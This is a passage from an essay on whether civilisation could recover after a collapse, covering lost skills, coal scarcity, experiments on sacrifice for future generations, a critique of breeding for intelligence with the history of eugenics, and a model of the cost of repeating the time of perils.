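Because the formula uses the logarithm of N, a fall in the total population has a relatively small effect. A connected world of 8 billion could keep skills with a ratio of up to 23.4, and a connected world of 300 million could keep skills with a ratio of up to 20.1. But if the 300 million lived in isolated groups of 10,000, each group could keep skills only up to a ratio of 9.8. So on this model, survivors would lose far more from being cut off from one another than from the fall in total population.

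Critics dispute how well the model fits the evidence. Its best-known example is Tasmania, where people stopped making bone tools in the millennia after rising seas cut them off from mainland Australia. Critics reply that the Tasmanians may no longer have needed those tools. They also argue that archaeologists can't reliably estimate the size of ancient populations, and that the variety of tools foragers use seems to depend more on climate and food supply than on population size. The model also leaves out writing, which would let a talented pupil learn from someone long dead. Even if the model is correct, the loss would be permanent only if the groups stayed small and isolated.

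### Delay and permanence

| Proposed barrier | How long it might last | Ways round it | What would make it permanent |
|---|---|---|---|
| No easily mined coal | Millions of years | Charcoal, water power | Neither can support the first steps of industry |
| Scattered metals | Indefinitely, for scarce metals | Careful recycling, poor ores | Too little energy to work poor ores |
| Scarce phosphorus | Indefinitely, for rich deposits | Manure, bones | Yields too low to free people from farming |
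| Extreme warming | Hundreds of thousands of years | Farming in cooler places | No farming anywhere until humanity dies out |
| Low fertility | Until norms or groups change | Growth of high-fertility groups | Nothing, since it ends in extinction |
| Lost skills | Until groups grow and make contact | Books, trade | Groups stay small and isolated |

Lack of fuel is the best candidate for a permanent barrier, because coal would not form again in time and every society that has industrialised relied on fossil fuels or on machinery from societies that did. Charcoal and water power might still be enough, since societies with coal nearby had little reason to try industrialising without it. Hoyle was far too confident that recovery would fail, given how much coal remains. But his argument gets stronger with every decade of mining, and no experiment has shown that a society could industrialise without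 coal.

If there is a 50% chance that a collapse will come only after the easily mined coal has gone, and then a 25% chance that the substitutes fail, the chance of permanent failure from this cause is 12.5%. The 25% figure is little more than a guess.

The barriers that only delay recovery could together keep survivors from ever recovering if the delay were long enough. At a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, survivors would be more likely to die out than to recover only if recovery took nearly ten times as long as the 90,000 years in Rodriguez's pessimistic case. If the risk were one in 87,000 a year, a 90,000-year recovery would be long enough to make extinction more likely.

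The substitutes for coal might also work but take several generations to return more than they cost. Survivors would then be able to recover but would stay stuck unless some of them were willing to pay for a project that would mainly benefit their descendants.

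## Would people in the trap have reason to escape it?

The optimist on LessWrong expected that some survivors would work for recovery even if only their descendants stood to benefit. The *escape argument* has four steps:

1. Being permanently stuck is bad enough that it should guide our choices.
2. What should guide our choices can also guide the choices of the people who are stuck.
3. So some of them, at some time, would try to escape.
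4. So the civilisation would not be stuck permanently.

Someone who thinks that only present people count can reject the argument's opening claim, but anyone who fears a permanent collapse more than a temporary one has to find fault with a later step. The argument could fail there because people don't always act on the reasons they have, or because those who act don't always succeed.

### Reasons for us and reasons for them

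On the total view, being stuck is so bad mainly because quadrillions of lives never begin. The people who are stuck would not experience that loss, but they would experience hunger and the deaths of their children. Those are good reasons to dig a better well or train a midwife, but not to build a blast furnace that might benefit someone in two hundred years.

Some of them might still care about the lost future, but they would have to pay more to do anything about it. Suppose a project raises the chance of recovery by ε and costs the people who undertake it c, recovery is worth B, and people give benefits to distant strangers a weight of g compared with their own. The project is worth undertaking if

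g × ε × B > c

A rich country and a farming village could agree on everything on the left and still make opposite decisions because c differs. If the rich country spends 1% of its income on preventing a collapse, its people buy slightly fewer things. If the village has just enough grain to last until the harvest and gives 1% of it to charcoal burners, it loses three or four days' food, and in a bad year some of its children might die.

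This difference would hardly matter to a strict follower of the total view. With 75 quadrillion lives at stake, a project with a one-in-a-billion chance of securing them is worth 75 million lives in expectation, far more than any village could lose. But many people who want to prevent a collapse accept a weaker principle, perhaps that we should help distant strangers when doing so takes only a modest sacrifice. That principle gives us a reason to act but lets the villagers refuse, so they may choose differently from us even if they share our values exactly.

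They would also have to know what they were missing. After 30,000 years, they might have no record that anyone had ever lived differently, or might remember our technology only as the thing that caused the catastrophe. Even if they knew, a long history of failure would be evidence that recovery was impossible, which would lower ε.

### What people in 1860 would have given up

The sceptic's main objection was that people might understand what is at stake and still refuse to make the sacrifices needed to escape. The optimist had suggested that more intelligent people would foresee more distant benefits and maintain institutions that reward work towards long-term goals. The sceptic replied that in a stuck society, the people who go without might all be dead before anyone benefits. In the marshmallow test, by contrast, psychologists offer a child one marshmallow now or two later, and the child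 who waits gets to eat both, so waiting takes only foresight and self-control. Someone in a stuck society could foresee the benefits perfectly and still think it wrong to let their own children go hungry to achieve them. That would be a difference in values, which more intelligence would not necessarily remove.

The sceptic gave the example of 1860. Suppose everyone alive then had known about global warming and accepted that it was a real risk. Should they have stopped burning coal and natural gas to spare us the problem, and would they have, if it meant lower living standards and possibly more deaths?

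It is hard to believe they would have. Britain soon faced a milder version of the same choice. In 1865 the economist W. S. Jevons warned that the country was using up the cheap coal its prosperity depended on. He suggested compensating later generations by paying off the national debt rather than burning less coal. By 1913 Britain was mining more than three times as much coal as in 1860.

It is less clear whether they should have stopped. The world's emissions from fossil fuels in 1860 were only about 1% of today's, so giving up coal would have achieved little unless every later generation had given it up too. It would also have made those generations much poorer. If industry really can't get started without coal, giving it up would have made their descendants a stuck civilisation, and on the optimist's values the people of 1860 were right to keep burning it. The example is good evidence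 that people resist becoming poorer for strangers who are not yet born, but the sacrifice wouldn't clearly have left those strangers better off. The people in a stuck civilisation would face a clearer choice, since they would be giving something up so that their descendants could be richer.

### Experiments on sacrifice for later generations

In 2014 Hauser, Rand and colleagues tried to measure how willing people are to make this kind of sacrifice, using the Intergenerational Goods Game they introduced in *Cooperating with the future*. They recruited Americans online and put them in groups of five, each representing one generation. The first group started with a common pool of 100 units, and each member could take up to 20, for a bonus of up to a dollar. If the group took 50 units or fewer, the pool refilled for the next group. If it took more, every later group got nothing. After each generation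 there was an 80% chance of another. Players who took less than they could were giving up money to help strangers who could never repay them.

About 68% of players were generous, taking no more than their fair share of 10 units, but in most groups a greedy minority emptied the pool. Of the 18 games that continued to a second generation, only four still had a full pool. Two did by the third generation, and none did by the fourth. If generous players take exactly 10 units and the others take more, the pool refills only when all five players are generous. With 68% of players generous, that happens about 15% of the time.

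Hauser and colleagues then let each group vote. Each member proposed an amount, and everyone received the median proposal. All 20 pools lasted until their games ended. Under this rule, three generous players out of five are enough, and 81% of groups would have at least that many if 68% of players were generous. The share proposing 10 units or fewer actually rose to 88%, which makes a generous majority almost certain. People seem more willing to hold back when they know nobody else can take advantage of it. When two of the five could ignore the vote, most of the benefit disappeared. In simulations based on the players' choices, 1.5% of pools survived 15 generations under this weaker rule, compared with 84% when the vote bound everyone.

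Camerer, Dreber and colleagues repeated the comparison between voting and free choice in the first generation of this game as one of 21 experiments in *Evaluating the replicability of social science experiments in Nature and Science*. FORRT's *Cooperating with the future*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, records that replication as successful.

Lohse and Waichman (2020), in *The effects of contemporaneous peer punishment on cooperation with the future*, moved the game to a laboratory and raised the stakes. Each generation had three members with €10 each, who had to give up €15 between them for the next generation to receive anything. Of 17 sequences, five reached the second generation, two reached the third, and none reached the fourth. In another 18 sequences, members could pay to reduce one another's earnings after seeing who had contributed. Ten of these reached the second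 generation, five the third and three the fourth. Peer punishment worked less well than voting had, but it doesn't need a central authority, which survivors of a collapse might lack.

Voting also helped when players didn't know exactly how much they had to leave. In *Voting Sustains Intergenerational Cooperation, Even When the Tipping Point Threshold is Ambiguous* (Balmford, Marino and Hauser, 2023), the pool refilled if a group took 40 units or fewer. It refilled 17% of the time without voting and 88% with it. When players knew only that the limit lay between 30 and 50 units, it refilled 23% of the time without voting and 85% with it.

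A post on the Oxford blog Practical Ethics asked whether voting in the original study made more people feel responsible for the future or just let those who already felt responsible act on it. Balmford and colleagues give a partial answer. In their simulations with a known limit, groups choosing freely refilled the pool 19% of the time. Applying the median rule to the same choices raised this to 33%, but groups that knew they were voting refilled it 90% of the time. Most of the improvement therefore came from people choosing differently, though perhaps they did so because they trusted the rule rather than because they felt more responsible.

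In *Intragenerational conflict undermines cooperation with the future*, Bayle, Pinçon and colleagues (2026) compared generations of three people with generations of one. In the first generation, 97.8% of people deciding alone left enough for the pool to refill, whereas only 69.9% of those in groups of three kept to their fair share. From these cooperation rates, they calculated that the resource would last an average of 4.7 generations out of five with lone deciders and 1.7 with groups. In their simulations, the groups' resource lasted somewhat longer than this, because some members took very little and made up for others. They conclude that people mostly care about later generations but don't trust their contemporaries to hold back too.

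This is encouraging for the optimist, because it suggests that many people are willing to sacrifice for future strangers. But the players gave up small amounts of money, not food their children needed. When Hauser and colleagues made the sacrifice larger, even voting worked less well. Each time they lowered the share a generation could safely take by 10 percentage points, the chance that a pool survived fell by about 15 points.

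The benefits in these games also went to the next group, whereas people who start rebuilding an industry might be helping people ten generations away. Agneman, Henriks and colleagues (2024), in *Intergenerational altruism and climate policy preferences*, asked 1,615 adults in Sweden to divide imaginary resources between people living today and in 2100, 2300 and 2500. On average they gave most to the present and less to each later date. People who start a ten-generation project also have no chance of inheriting the result. Chang, Kristensen and colleagues (2021), in *Having a stake in the future and perceived population density*, found that people generally left more of a resource when they had a 50% chance of inheriting it themselves, although the effect disappeared when they could hear recordings of people chatting.

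Later generations would also have to continue the effort. If each generation cooperated as often as the voting groups that knew the limit in Balmford and colleagues' experiment, ten in a row would cooperate about 26% of the time. At the rate for groups that didn't vote, this would happen about once in 60 million attempts. Founders might therefore try to commit their successors in advance. Halali and Perez (2025), in *Binding the future boosts intergenerational sustainability*, found widespread support for mechanisms that do this, even when they were costly. Outside a laboratory, such a commitment needs an institution, such as a court or priesthood, that outlives its founders and keeps the same aim.

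### Projects that lasted for centuries

In the game, one selfish generation ruins everything for the rest. Real projects can survive a generation that doesn't contribute. Builders started Cologne Cathedral in 1248 and stopped in the sixteenth century. The unfinished building then stood for nearly three hundred years with hardly any work done on it, until builders started again in 1842 and finished in 1880. Most people in medieval Europe were farmers, yet their societies could spare masons and carpenters for generations, so poverty alone would not prevent a stuck civilisation from taking on a very long project.

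But the people who built Cologne Cathedral benefited from it long before it was finished in 1880. The clergy were using the choir by 1322, the masons earned wages, and donors hoped their gifts would help save their souls. The same is true of other long traditions. At Ise in Japan, people have rebuilt the main shrine roughly every twenty years since 690, apart from a gap of more than a century during a period of civil war. Each rebuilding gives worshippers a new shrine and teaches young carpenters the craft. Dutch communities have maintained dykes since the Middle Ages, and the dykes protect the people who repair them from flooding. These examples fit the sceptic's view that each step has to benefit the people who take it at the time, as long as we count prestige and salvation as benefits.

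A purer case of planning for later generations began in the 1830s, when the Swedish state started planting oaks on the island of Visingsö to supply its navy with ship timber. The trees were ready in about 1975, when the navy no longer built oak ships. The planters were willing to provide for people more than a century away, but they could not foresee what those people would need. Survivors who knew something about our technology would have a better idea of what to aim for.

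We also mostly hear about the projects that succeeded. Work on Beauvais Cathedral began in 1225, but part of the choir vault fell in 1284, the central tower collapsed in 1573, and nobody ever built the nave. Many other long projects must have left even less behind, so we can't judge from a few famous successes how likely a new attempt would be to last.

A society that wanted to escape could try to make the early work rewarding. *Positive reputation for altruism toward future generations* (2023) reports that people think well of those who help future generations, even when this leaves others alive today worse off. If that held in a stuck society, people might admire an ironmaster whose furnace would not pay for itself for a century. A religion that made restoring lost knowledge a sacred duty could offer stronger rewards and keep the work going after its founders died. But a religion could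 just as easily teach that machines had destroyed the world and that nobody should build them again.

### Whether one society is enough

The optimist's last reply was that only one society, at any time, needs to have the motive.

How persuasive this is depends on how likely escape is compared with natural extinction. Let p be the chance that some society escapes in any given thousand years. At a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, the chance of dying out in a thousand years is about 1 in 870, so the chance that escape comes first is

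p ÷ (p + 1/870)

This is about 90% if p is 1%, 47% if p is 0.1%, and 8% if p is 0.01%.

Suppose a society makes a serious attempt to escape once every 10,000 years on average, and one attempt in ten succeeds. Then p is 1%, and escape is likely. If attempts come only once every 100,000 years, p is 0.1%, and survivors are slightly more likely to die out than to escape. If only one in a hundred of those rarer attempts succeeds, p is 0.01%. Survivors would then make, on average, eight or nine attempts before a natural disaster killed them, and all of them would probably fail.

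The optimist can point out that any one society's chance of escaping could be tiny. If the 300 million people in the stuck civilisation lived in 300 separate societies of a million each, p would be 1% even if each society had only a one in 30,000 chance of escaping per thousand years. So a motive to escape could be enough even if hardly any society ever had it.

But the societies would not be independent of one another. One that spent its surplus on experiments would have less for soldiers, so a neighbour might conquer it before the experiments produced anything useful. Societies that traded and intermarried might also come to share a religion or a distrust of machines. Having 300 of them would then help much less than the calculation implies.

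If people in the stuck civilisation believed the optimist's reply, they might also be tempted to leave the work to somebody else. Waiting one generation of 30 years would carry only about a 1 in 29,000 chance of losing the future to a natural disaster. But on the total view, if recovery gave humanity just a 1% chance of reaching 75 quadrillion lives, the delay would still mean an expected loss of about 26 billion lives. Few people trying to survive a winter would be moved by that, and the next generation would have the same excuse to wait.

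Nobody knows what p is, and this uncertainty lowers the chance of escape. Suppose p is equally likely to be 1% or, because of some lasting taboo, only 0.001%. The chance of escape is 90% in the first case and 1% in the second, so the overall chance is about 45%. Putting the average value of p, about 0.5%, into the formula would give 81%, which is too high because p would keep the same value for the whole of the civilisation's history.

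The same is true, even more strongly, if escape might be physically impossible. If w is again the chance that survivors lack something they can't replace, we have to multiply each of the 90%, 47% and 8% above by 1 − w.

| Chance of escape per thousand years, if escape is possible | Certainly possible | 20% chance it is impossible | 50% chance it is impossible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90% | 72% | 45% |
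| 0.1% | 47% | 37% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 8% | 6% | 4% |

More attempts can raise p, but they don't change w. If there is a 20% chance that escape is impossible, raising p from 1% to 10% per thousand years would improve survivors' overall chance of escaping only from 72% to 79%.

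## Would greater intelligence get them out?

The optimist on LessWrong thought that a society without advanced technology could escape by selectively breeding its own members, as farmers do with livestock. Over many generations people would become more intelligent, and so better at foreseeing distant benefits and running institutions that serve long-term goals. *Smarter humans, not artificial intellegence*, an essay on the same forum, makes a similar claim about the present: that breeding and genetic modification would probably reduce existential risk more in the short and medium term than studying AI risk would.

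The sceptic thought the plan would solve nothing and might cause an enormous amount of suffering. Even if a society could breed more intelligent people, they would help it escape only if they were better at long-term projects and a lack of such people was keeping it stuck.

### The breeder's equation

Breeders predict the effect of selection with a simple formula:

response = heritability × selection differential

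The selection differential is how far the parents' average for a trait exceeds their whole generation's average, counting each parent once per child. Heritability is the share of the variation in the trait that comes from genetic differences parents pass on. The response is the change in the trait's average from one generation to the next.

Suppose the differential is 0.05 standard deviations and heritability is 0.5. The response is then 0.025 standard deviations a generation, or about 0.4 IQ points, since a standard deviation is 15 points. If nothing else changes, the average would rise by 15 points in 40 generations, or about 1,160 years at 29 years a generation.

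Selection this weak would hardly be noticeable in daily life. It would occur if people in the higher-scoring half of a stable population had, on average, a quarter of a child more than people in the other half. Stronger selection would work much faster.

| Who has children | IQ points gained per generation | Generations to gain 15 points | Generations if heritability is 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher-scoring half has 0.25 more each | 0.4 | 40 | 100 |
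| Higher-scoring half has 1 more each | 1.5 | 10 | 25 |
| Only the higher-scoring half | 6 | 2 to 3 | 6 to 7 |
| Only the top tenth | 13 | 1 to 2 | 3 |

A society would therefore have to choose between a quick breeding programme and a gentle one. Livestock breeders often let only the best few males reproduce, but a human society that selected only its top tenth would have to forbid nine in ten people from having children. Natural hazards, at least, are rare enough to allow time for the gentle programme. At a natural extinction risk of one in 870,000 a year, a civilisation has about a 0.13% chance of dying out in 1,160 years.

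### Why the gain might be smaller

A stuck society would struggle to tell who should have more children. *Constructing fictional eugenics (LW edition)*, a forum post about how an invented society might do this, ranks reading the genomes of several embryos as the best method, reading the parents' genomes second, and looking at the parents' relatives and achievements last. Subsistence farmers could use only the last. If the elders' judgements had a correlation of 0.4 with ability, the effective differential would fall from 0.05 to 0.02, and the same gain would take 100 generations. The elders might also mistake wealth for talent and favour landowners' children.

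Heritability could be lower too. The figure of 0.5 comes mostly from studies of twins in rich countries, where few children go hungry. If some children in a village are badly malnourished and others are not, more of the difference between them comes from food and less from genes. In *Cultural Evolution of Genetic Heritability*, Uchiyama, Spicer and Muthukrishna (2021) argue that heritability varies between societies and over time, and that cultural change can hide, reveal or reverse the effect of a gene. For example, a variant that helped people absorb iodine might matter a great deal in a mountain valley until traders brought dried fish from the coast.

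Researchers disagree about heritability even in rich countries. *Missing Heritability* quotes the geneticist Sasha Gusev's view that twin studies either overstate it two- or threefold or measure something else. If 0.5 is too high by that much, 40 generations of weak selection would add 5 to 7.5 points instead of 15. Wolfram and colleagues are more confident about genetic effects. In *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability*, they compared siblings, who share a family background, and found that a genetic score predicted differences in ability between them about 88% as well as between unrelated people. That supports the claim that genes matter, but it doesn't show how large their total effect is, let alone how large it would be in a famine.

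Selection can also have side effects. Dairy cows became less fertile as farmers bred them to give more milk. A human programme might have milder side effects, or none, but a stuck society would probably learn of any only after several generations.

### Selection in ancient genomes

People in Europe and the Near East may already have gone through an unplanned version of this. Akbari, Perry and colleagues calculated polygenic scores from the genomes of 15,836 ancient people (*Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*, 2026). These scores add up many genetic variants, weighting each by how strongly it goes with a trait in people alive today. Over 10,000 years, the average polygenic score for intelligence test performance rose by 0.74 standard deviations, and the score for years of schooling rose by 0.63.

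The rise of 0.74 is measured in standard deviations of the genetic score, not of IQ, so it does not amount to 11 IQ points. The score used in *Inferring intelligence of ancient people based on modern genomic studies* explains only about 5% of the variation in intelligence, so the rise predicts a gain of about 2.5 points. The true genetic change could be several times larger, because the score misses most of the relevant variants, or close to zero, if the score reflects something other than intelligence.

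Geneticists have made that kind of mistake before. For about a decade, many believed that natural selection had recently changed the height of Europeans. Gusev explains the error in *How population stratification led to a decade of sensationally false genetic findings*. If northerners are taller because of their environment, any variant that happens to be more common in the north will appear to increase height, and these errors add up over thousands of variants. In 2019 researchers found that this accounted for all or nearly all of the apparent selection. The problem is worse for cognitive scores. Gusev reports that Tan and colleagues compared genetic effects estimated across a population with effects estimated within families, which removes most differences in background. Confounding appeared to account for about 10% of the population effect for height, but more than 60% for cognitive performance.

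Akbari and colleagues tested for this problem. Without correction, their data show overwhelming evidence that the height score changed, but with their correction the evidence disappears. They also recalculated the schooling score using effects measured in East Asia, where any hidden population structure would be unrelated to that of ancient Europe, and still found selection. Effects measured within families also suggested selection, though much less strongly. *Ancient regulatory evolution shapes individual language abilities in present-day humans* also finds a rising score for general cognition, in 3,244 ancient people. *Multivariate genome-wide association analysis of dyslexia and quantitative reading skill*, however, finds no overall selection on variants linked to dyslexia over the past 15,000 years.

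So something probably did change, but nobody knows which trait selection was favouring. Most of the people in the data could not read, let alone take an intelligence test. Akbari and colleagues note that the variants that raise the cognitive scores overlap heavily with those that lower the risk of type 2 diabetes, so selection may have been acting on how bodies store fat. If a stuck society bred for the same variants, its people might become slightly cleverer but also less likely to survive a famine.

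Most of the change in the scores had happened by about 2,000 years ago, and the trend since then is close to flat. This weakens the case that greater intelligence would get a stuck civilisation out. If the scores do track intelligence, the people who built the first steam engines had inherited roughly the same ability as people in Roman times, so Rome probably didn't need another 15 IQ points to industrialise. Survivors of a collapse would inherit that ability too.

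Migration could also undo the programme. *The contribution of gene flow, selection, and genetic drift* (Simon and Coop, 2024) analysed two series of ancient genomes, one from Britain and one from Bohemia, and found that migration explained most of the change in how common each genetic variant was. Suppose a society gains 0.4 points a generation from selection, but a tenth of each generation's parents come from neighbouring societies that don't select. After 40 generations it would be only about 3 points ahead of its neighbours. To keep most of the gain, it would have to stop its members from marrying outsiders for a thousand years.

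### Selection in the past century

Selection on these traits can also change direction. According to *Human Capital Mediates Natural Selection in Contemporary Humans*, variants associated with more schooling have recently become less common because the people who carry them have fewer children, although the decline seems small. The paper's explanation is that higher earnings make children more affordable but also increase the income parents lose when they take time off to raise them. Which effect is stronger depends on the economy.

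*Morphometric traits predict educational attainment independently of socioeconomic background* reports that in twentieth-century Estonia, women with only primary education had 0.5 to 0.75 more children than women with degrees. That gap is between the two extremes of schooling, but it is two or three times as large as the quarter of a child in the illustration, and it runs the other way. *Natural selection on reproductive timing varies by education in twentieth-century Estonia* finds that selection on education ran in opposite directions in men and women.

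Even this evidence may be partly an artefact. Gusev notes that when Tan and colleagues used effects measured within families, genetic variants linked to schooling had no clear link to how many children people had, and variants linked to cognitive performance went with slightly more children, though the estimates are very uncertain. If researchers with millions of genomes can't agree on the direction of selection today, village elders would have little chance of checking whether their programme was working.

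### Intelligence and patience

The optimist's first claim was that intelligent people see further ahead. Psychologists test something close to this by asking people to choose between a small reward soon and a larger one later. In 2008 Shamosh and Gray pooled 24 studies and found a correlation of about 0.23 between intelligence and willingness to wait. *Individual Differences in Intertemporal Choice*, a review, cites later large studies with correlations between 0.17 and 0.31.

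With a correlation of 0.25, intelligence accounts for about 6% of the variation in patience. Even if the link is entirely causal, raising average intelligence by 15 points would raise average patience by only a quarter of a standard deviation. About 60% of people would be more patient than the typical person was before. The link may not be entirely causal, since mental abilities such as self-control could contribute to both intelligence and patience.

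A society that wanted patience would do better to select for it directly. *Genome-wide association study of delay discounting identifies 11 loci* cites twin estimates that put the heritability of patience between 35% and 62%, similar to the figure assumed for intelligence. The same strength of selection that raised patience by a quarter of a standard deviation indirectly would then raise it by about one standard deviation. But the paper also links unusual patience to anorexia and obsessive-compulsive disorder. And patience isn't always wise for people who live close to starvation, because they may die if they give up grain today for more next year.

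In these tests, the person who waits also gets the reward. The experiments on sacrifice for later generations are closer to what escape would require. The main obstacle in those experiments was that people didn't trust their contemporaries.

Exceptional people may matter more to progress than the average does. If the average IQ rose by 15 points, the share of people above 145 on the old scale would rise from about 0.13% to 2.3%, so a society of a million would have about 23,000 of them instead of 1,350. That is a large change if progress depends on a few inventors. But most of these potential inventors would have to spend their lives farming unless other people could grow enough food for them.

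### Ability or institutions

Some evidence supports the optimist's second claim, that intelligence helps people maintain institutions. In 2019 Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos sorted players into groups by their scores on a reasoning test and had them play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which cheating a partner brings an immediate gain but leaves both players worse off later. The higher-scoring groups learned to keep cooperating, while cooperation tended to break down in the lower-scoring groups. As in the tests of patience, the players who cooperated were also the ones who benefited.

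Changing the rules can have a large effect even when the people stay the same, as Balmford and colleagues found when they let groups vote. Korea is a much larger example. It was one country until 1945, and by South Korean estimates, income per person in the South is now more than twenty times that in the North. Genetic selection could not have produced that gap in three generations.

Ability still matters, because somebody has to design the rules and notice when they stop working. But the examples suggest that a stuck society would gain more, and much sooner, from a better way of making decisions than from several centuries of selection for ability.

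### Plans without materials

The sceptic objected to the plan, arguing that survivors with books would already know how our technology worked, and would lack materials and quick returns rather than intelligence. The sceptic also doubted that we had overlooked any simple technology that cleverer people could use instead.

This argument is persuasive if the books survive and the plans in them suit the survivors' world. But most of our plans assume coal, and more intelligent people might find a way to industrialise without it. If the books had crumbled, the survivors would also have to rediscover much of what we know, so intelligence would matter more.

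We can use the formula for the race between escape and natural extinction to estimate roughly how much greater intelligence could help. Suppose it triples the chance of escaping in any thousand years. If that chance was 0.1%, the overall chance of escape rises from 47% to 72%. If it was already 1%, the overall chance rises only from 90% to 96%. A 50% chance that some missing material makes escape impossible would halve all these figures. Tripling is a guess, and a generous one if the society has books and good land but no fuel.

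### The institution the plan needs first

A gentle programme has to last for forty generations. If each generation has a 95% chance of continuing it, the chance that all forty do is about 13%. Each generation would need about a 98% chance of continuing it for the programme to have an even chance of reaching the end. If each generation continued it at the 88% rate of the voting groups in Balmford and colleagues' experiment, the programme would almost never reach the end.

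This makes the plan circular. It is meant to produce people who can run institutions with aims centuries ahead, but only such an institution could carry it out. A society disciplined enough to follow one policy for 1,160 years could instead plant forests for charcoal, which might start to supply fuel within a few decades.

Early gains are unlikely to strengthen the institution enough for the programme to support itself, because the gain in the first generation is only 0.4 points. To detect a change that small, the society would have to give the same test to roughly 13,000 people in each generation, and one bad harvest could hide the result. The founders would be asking people to change whom they married and how many children they had, without being able to show them that it was doing any good.

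The optimist has a better reply: genetic gains are harder to lose than the pool in the experiments. If a generation stops selecting, the earlier gains remain unless selection reverses or outsiders dilute them. Selection might not even need to be planned. If a society happened to admire scholars and give them dowries and good land, they might raise more surviving children than their neighbours. People would follow such a custom for its immediate benefits. But it would last only as long as the economy rewarded it, and in modern Estonia the women who stayed longest in education had the fewest children.

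### Coercion and the record of eugenics

It isn't wrong to want people to be more intelligent, or to marry someone because they are clever. In the forum discussion *directed evolution and selective breeding of smarter animal populations*, one commenter objects to forcing the animals to breed, not to making them more intelligent. The objection to forced breeding is much stronger when it is done to people.

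Governments have tried to raise intelligence by preventing some people from having children. In 1927 the United States Supreme Court allowed Virginia to sterilise Carrie Buck on the grounds that she, her mother and her baby daughter were all "feeble-minded". The evidence about the daughter came largely from a social worker who had looked at her when she was a few months old. The girl later made her school's honour roll. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under similar laws. Sweden sterilised about 63,000 between the 1930s and the 1970s, many of them under pressure. Nazi Germany sterilised about 400,000 people and went on to murder more than 200,000 disabled or mentally ill people.

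The victims were mostly poor or in institutions, and officials often had little idea whether their conditions were hereditary. The sterilisations were cruel and would have been just as wrong had they worked, but they also achieved almost nothing by the eugenicists' own standards. The German programme sterilised about 0.6% of the population. If all of them had been two standard deviations below average in IQ, and heritability were 0.5, the next generation's average would have risen by about a tenth of an IQ point.

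A stuck society might promise to use only incentives, but where half of all children die before adulthood, the obvious incentive is food. If officials give extra grain to favoured families, more of the other families' children will die. The quarter of a child in the illustration would then be a difference in how many of their children people lose. In a society of a million people, about 39 million would be born under the programme over 1,160 years, and none of them could have agreed to it beforehand.

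Those in charge would also be tempted to conclude that their own group deserved to have more children. *Race Realism vs. 15,836 Ancient Genomes* (2026) describes how advocates of "race science" seized on an early version of Akbari and colleagues' results. The paper argues that the controls geneticists have developed count against the claim that genes explain differences in average test scores between racial groups. An official who wanted a particular answer could probably find a method that gave it. When Gusev switched from population data to family data, the ranking of the world's populations on a genetic score for cognitive performance changed, and it changed again when he altered a technical setting. He regards none of the rankings as meaningful.

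Someone who holds the total view might reply that almost any harm is justified if it improves the odds of securing 75 quadrillion lives. But the same reasoning could justify practically any atrocity, given a hopeful theory about its results, which is a reason to distrust it here. It also assumes that people had no better option and that the programme would help, when it might instead teach them to obey a caste of breeders.

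### Food, schooling and books

They would have better options. Severe iodine deficiency in early life lowers children's test scores by about 7 to 13 points. A society near the sea could prevent it with fish and seaweed, and could trade both inland. Treating intestinal worms and keeping latrines away from wells would spare children some of the illness that disrupts their growth and schooling. These gains come only once, but within a single generation, and parents have an immediate reason to want them because healthier children are more likely to live.

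Schooling also raises scores. In 2018 Ritchie and Tucker-Drob combined studies of more than 600,000 people and found that each extra year of education added roughly 1 to 5 points. Weak selection would need between 3 and 13 generations to match the gain from one year. Psychologists dispute how far these gains extend beyond the skills taught in school, and every generation has to pay for its own teachers. But a stuck society would badly need people who could read a manual and calculate the size of a waterwheel, whether or not those skills count as intelligence. Schooling can also be useful straight away, for example by teaching children to keep accounts for a merchant.

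Survivors could preserve knowledge without changing anyone's abilities. A library that recopied its books every two centuries would do so about six times in 1,160 years. If one generation neglected the work, the next could still do it, as long as the old copies were legible and its members had learned to read.

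## The case that collapse is costly even if recovery follows

Survivors who recovered would face today's dangers again and would have to avoid destroying themselves until they became secure. If they were less likely than we are to succeed, the collapse would have reduced humanity's chance of a secure future, even though it didn't leave civilisation permanently stuck.

### Going through the time of perils again

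Arepo (2025), in *Fruit-picking as an existential risk*, complains that researchers have studied the chance of recovery but have hardly asked what happens after it. He suspects they think the hard part is over by then, since our history proves that a civilisation can get this far, and he considers this recklessly optimistic. He compares the world's resources to the fruit on a very tall apple tree. People pick the lowest apples first and build ladders to reach the rest. If they lose their ladders, their successors have to start again with the lowest branches already bare.

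His model gives the chance that a civilisation gets through the time of perils after one collapse as

(1 − r)^(N × f)

Here r is the annual risk that the civilisation causes its own collapse, and N is the number of years the passage would take with our resources. *Friction*, f, is the factor by which progress takes longer because the easy resources are gone. After a second collapse the factor would be f², and so on.

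Arepo dates the start of our time of perils to 1945. In his most optimistic case it lasts 120 years, which he got by doubling Elon Musk's estimate of how long a Mars colony would take. We have survived 80 of those years, so 40 remain. At an annual risk of 0.1%, our chance of getting through them is 0.999 to the power of 40, or 96%. With a friction of 16, a rebuilt civilisation's time of perils would last 16 times 120 years, or 1,920 years, and its chance of getting through would be about 15%. The collapse would therefore be about 85% as bad as extinction (1 − 0.146/0.961).

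The cost is much lower if friction is low.

| Friction | Years the rebuilt civilisation needs | Its chance at 0.1% annual risk | Cost of the collapse at 0.1% | Cost at 0.3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 40 | 96% | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 120 | 89% | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| 1.4 | 170 | 84% | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| 4 | 480 | 62% | 0.36 | 0.73 |
| 16 | 1,920 | 15% | 0.85 | Almost 1 |

The collapse causes a loss even with a friction of 1, meaning that nothing is any harder the second time, because people would have to repeat the 80 dangerous years we have already survived. Repeating those years accounts for most of the loss at a friction of 1.4. There would be no loss only if the rebuilt civilisation got through the time of perils three times as fast as we will have done. Three times is also the bottom of Rodriguez's range for how much faster survivors would progress, but her estimate covers the return to industry,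 not the period after it.

Arepo illustrates each level of friction with a scenario. At a friction of 1.4, future civilisations face one main shortage that isn't too severe. At 4, a handful of problems multiply one another, such as scarce fossil fuels and depleted fertilisers. At 16, most energy has to come from the sun with no gains in efficiency, or climate change has made much of the land hard to live on. He loosely based these figures on how much energy different sources return per unit invested, and he thinks it is extremely hard to estimate friction even to within orders of magnitude.

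### Later attempts

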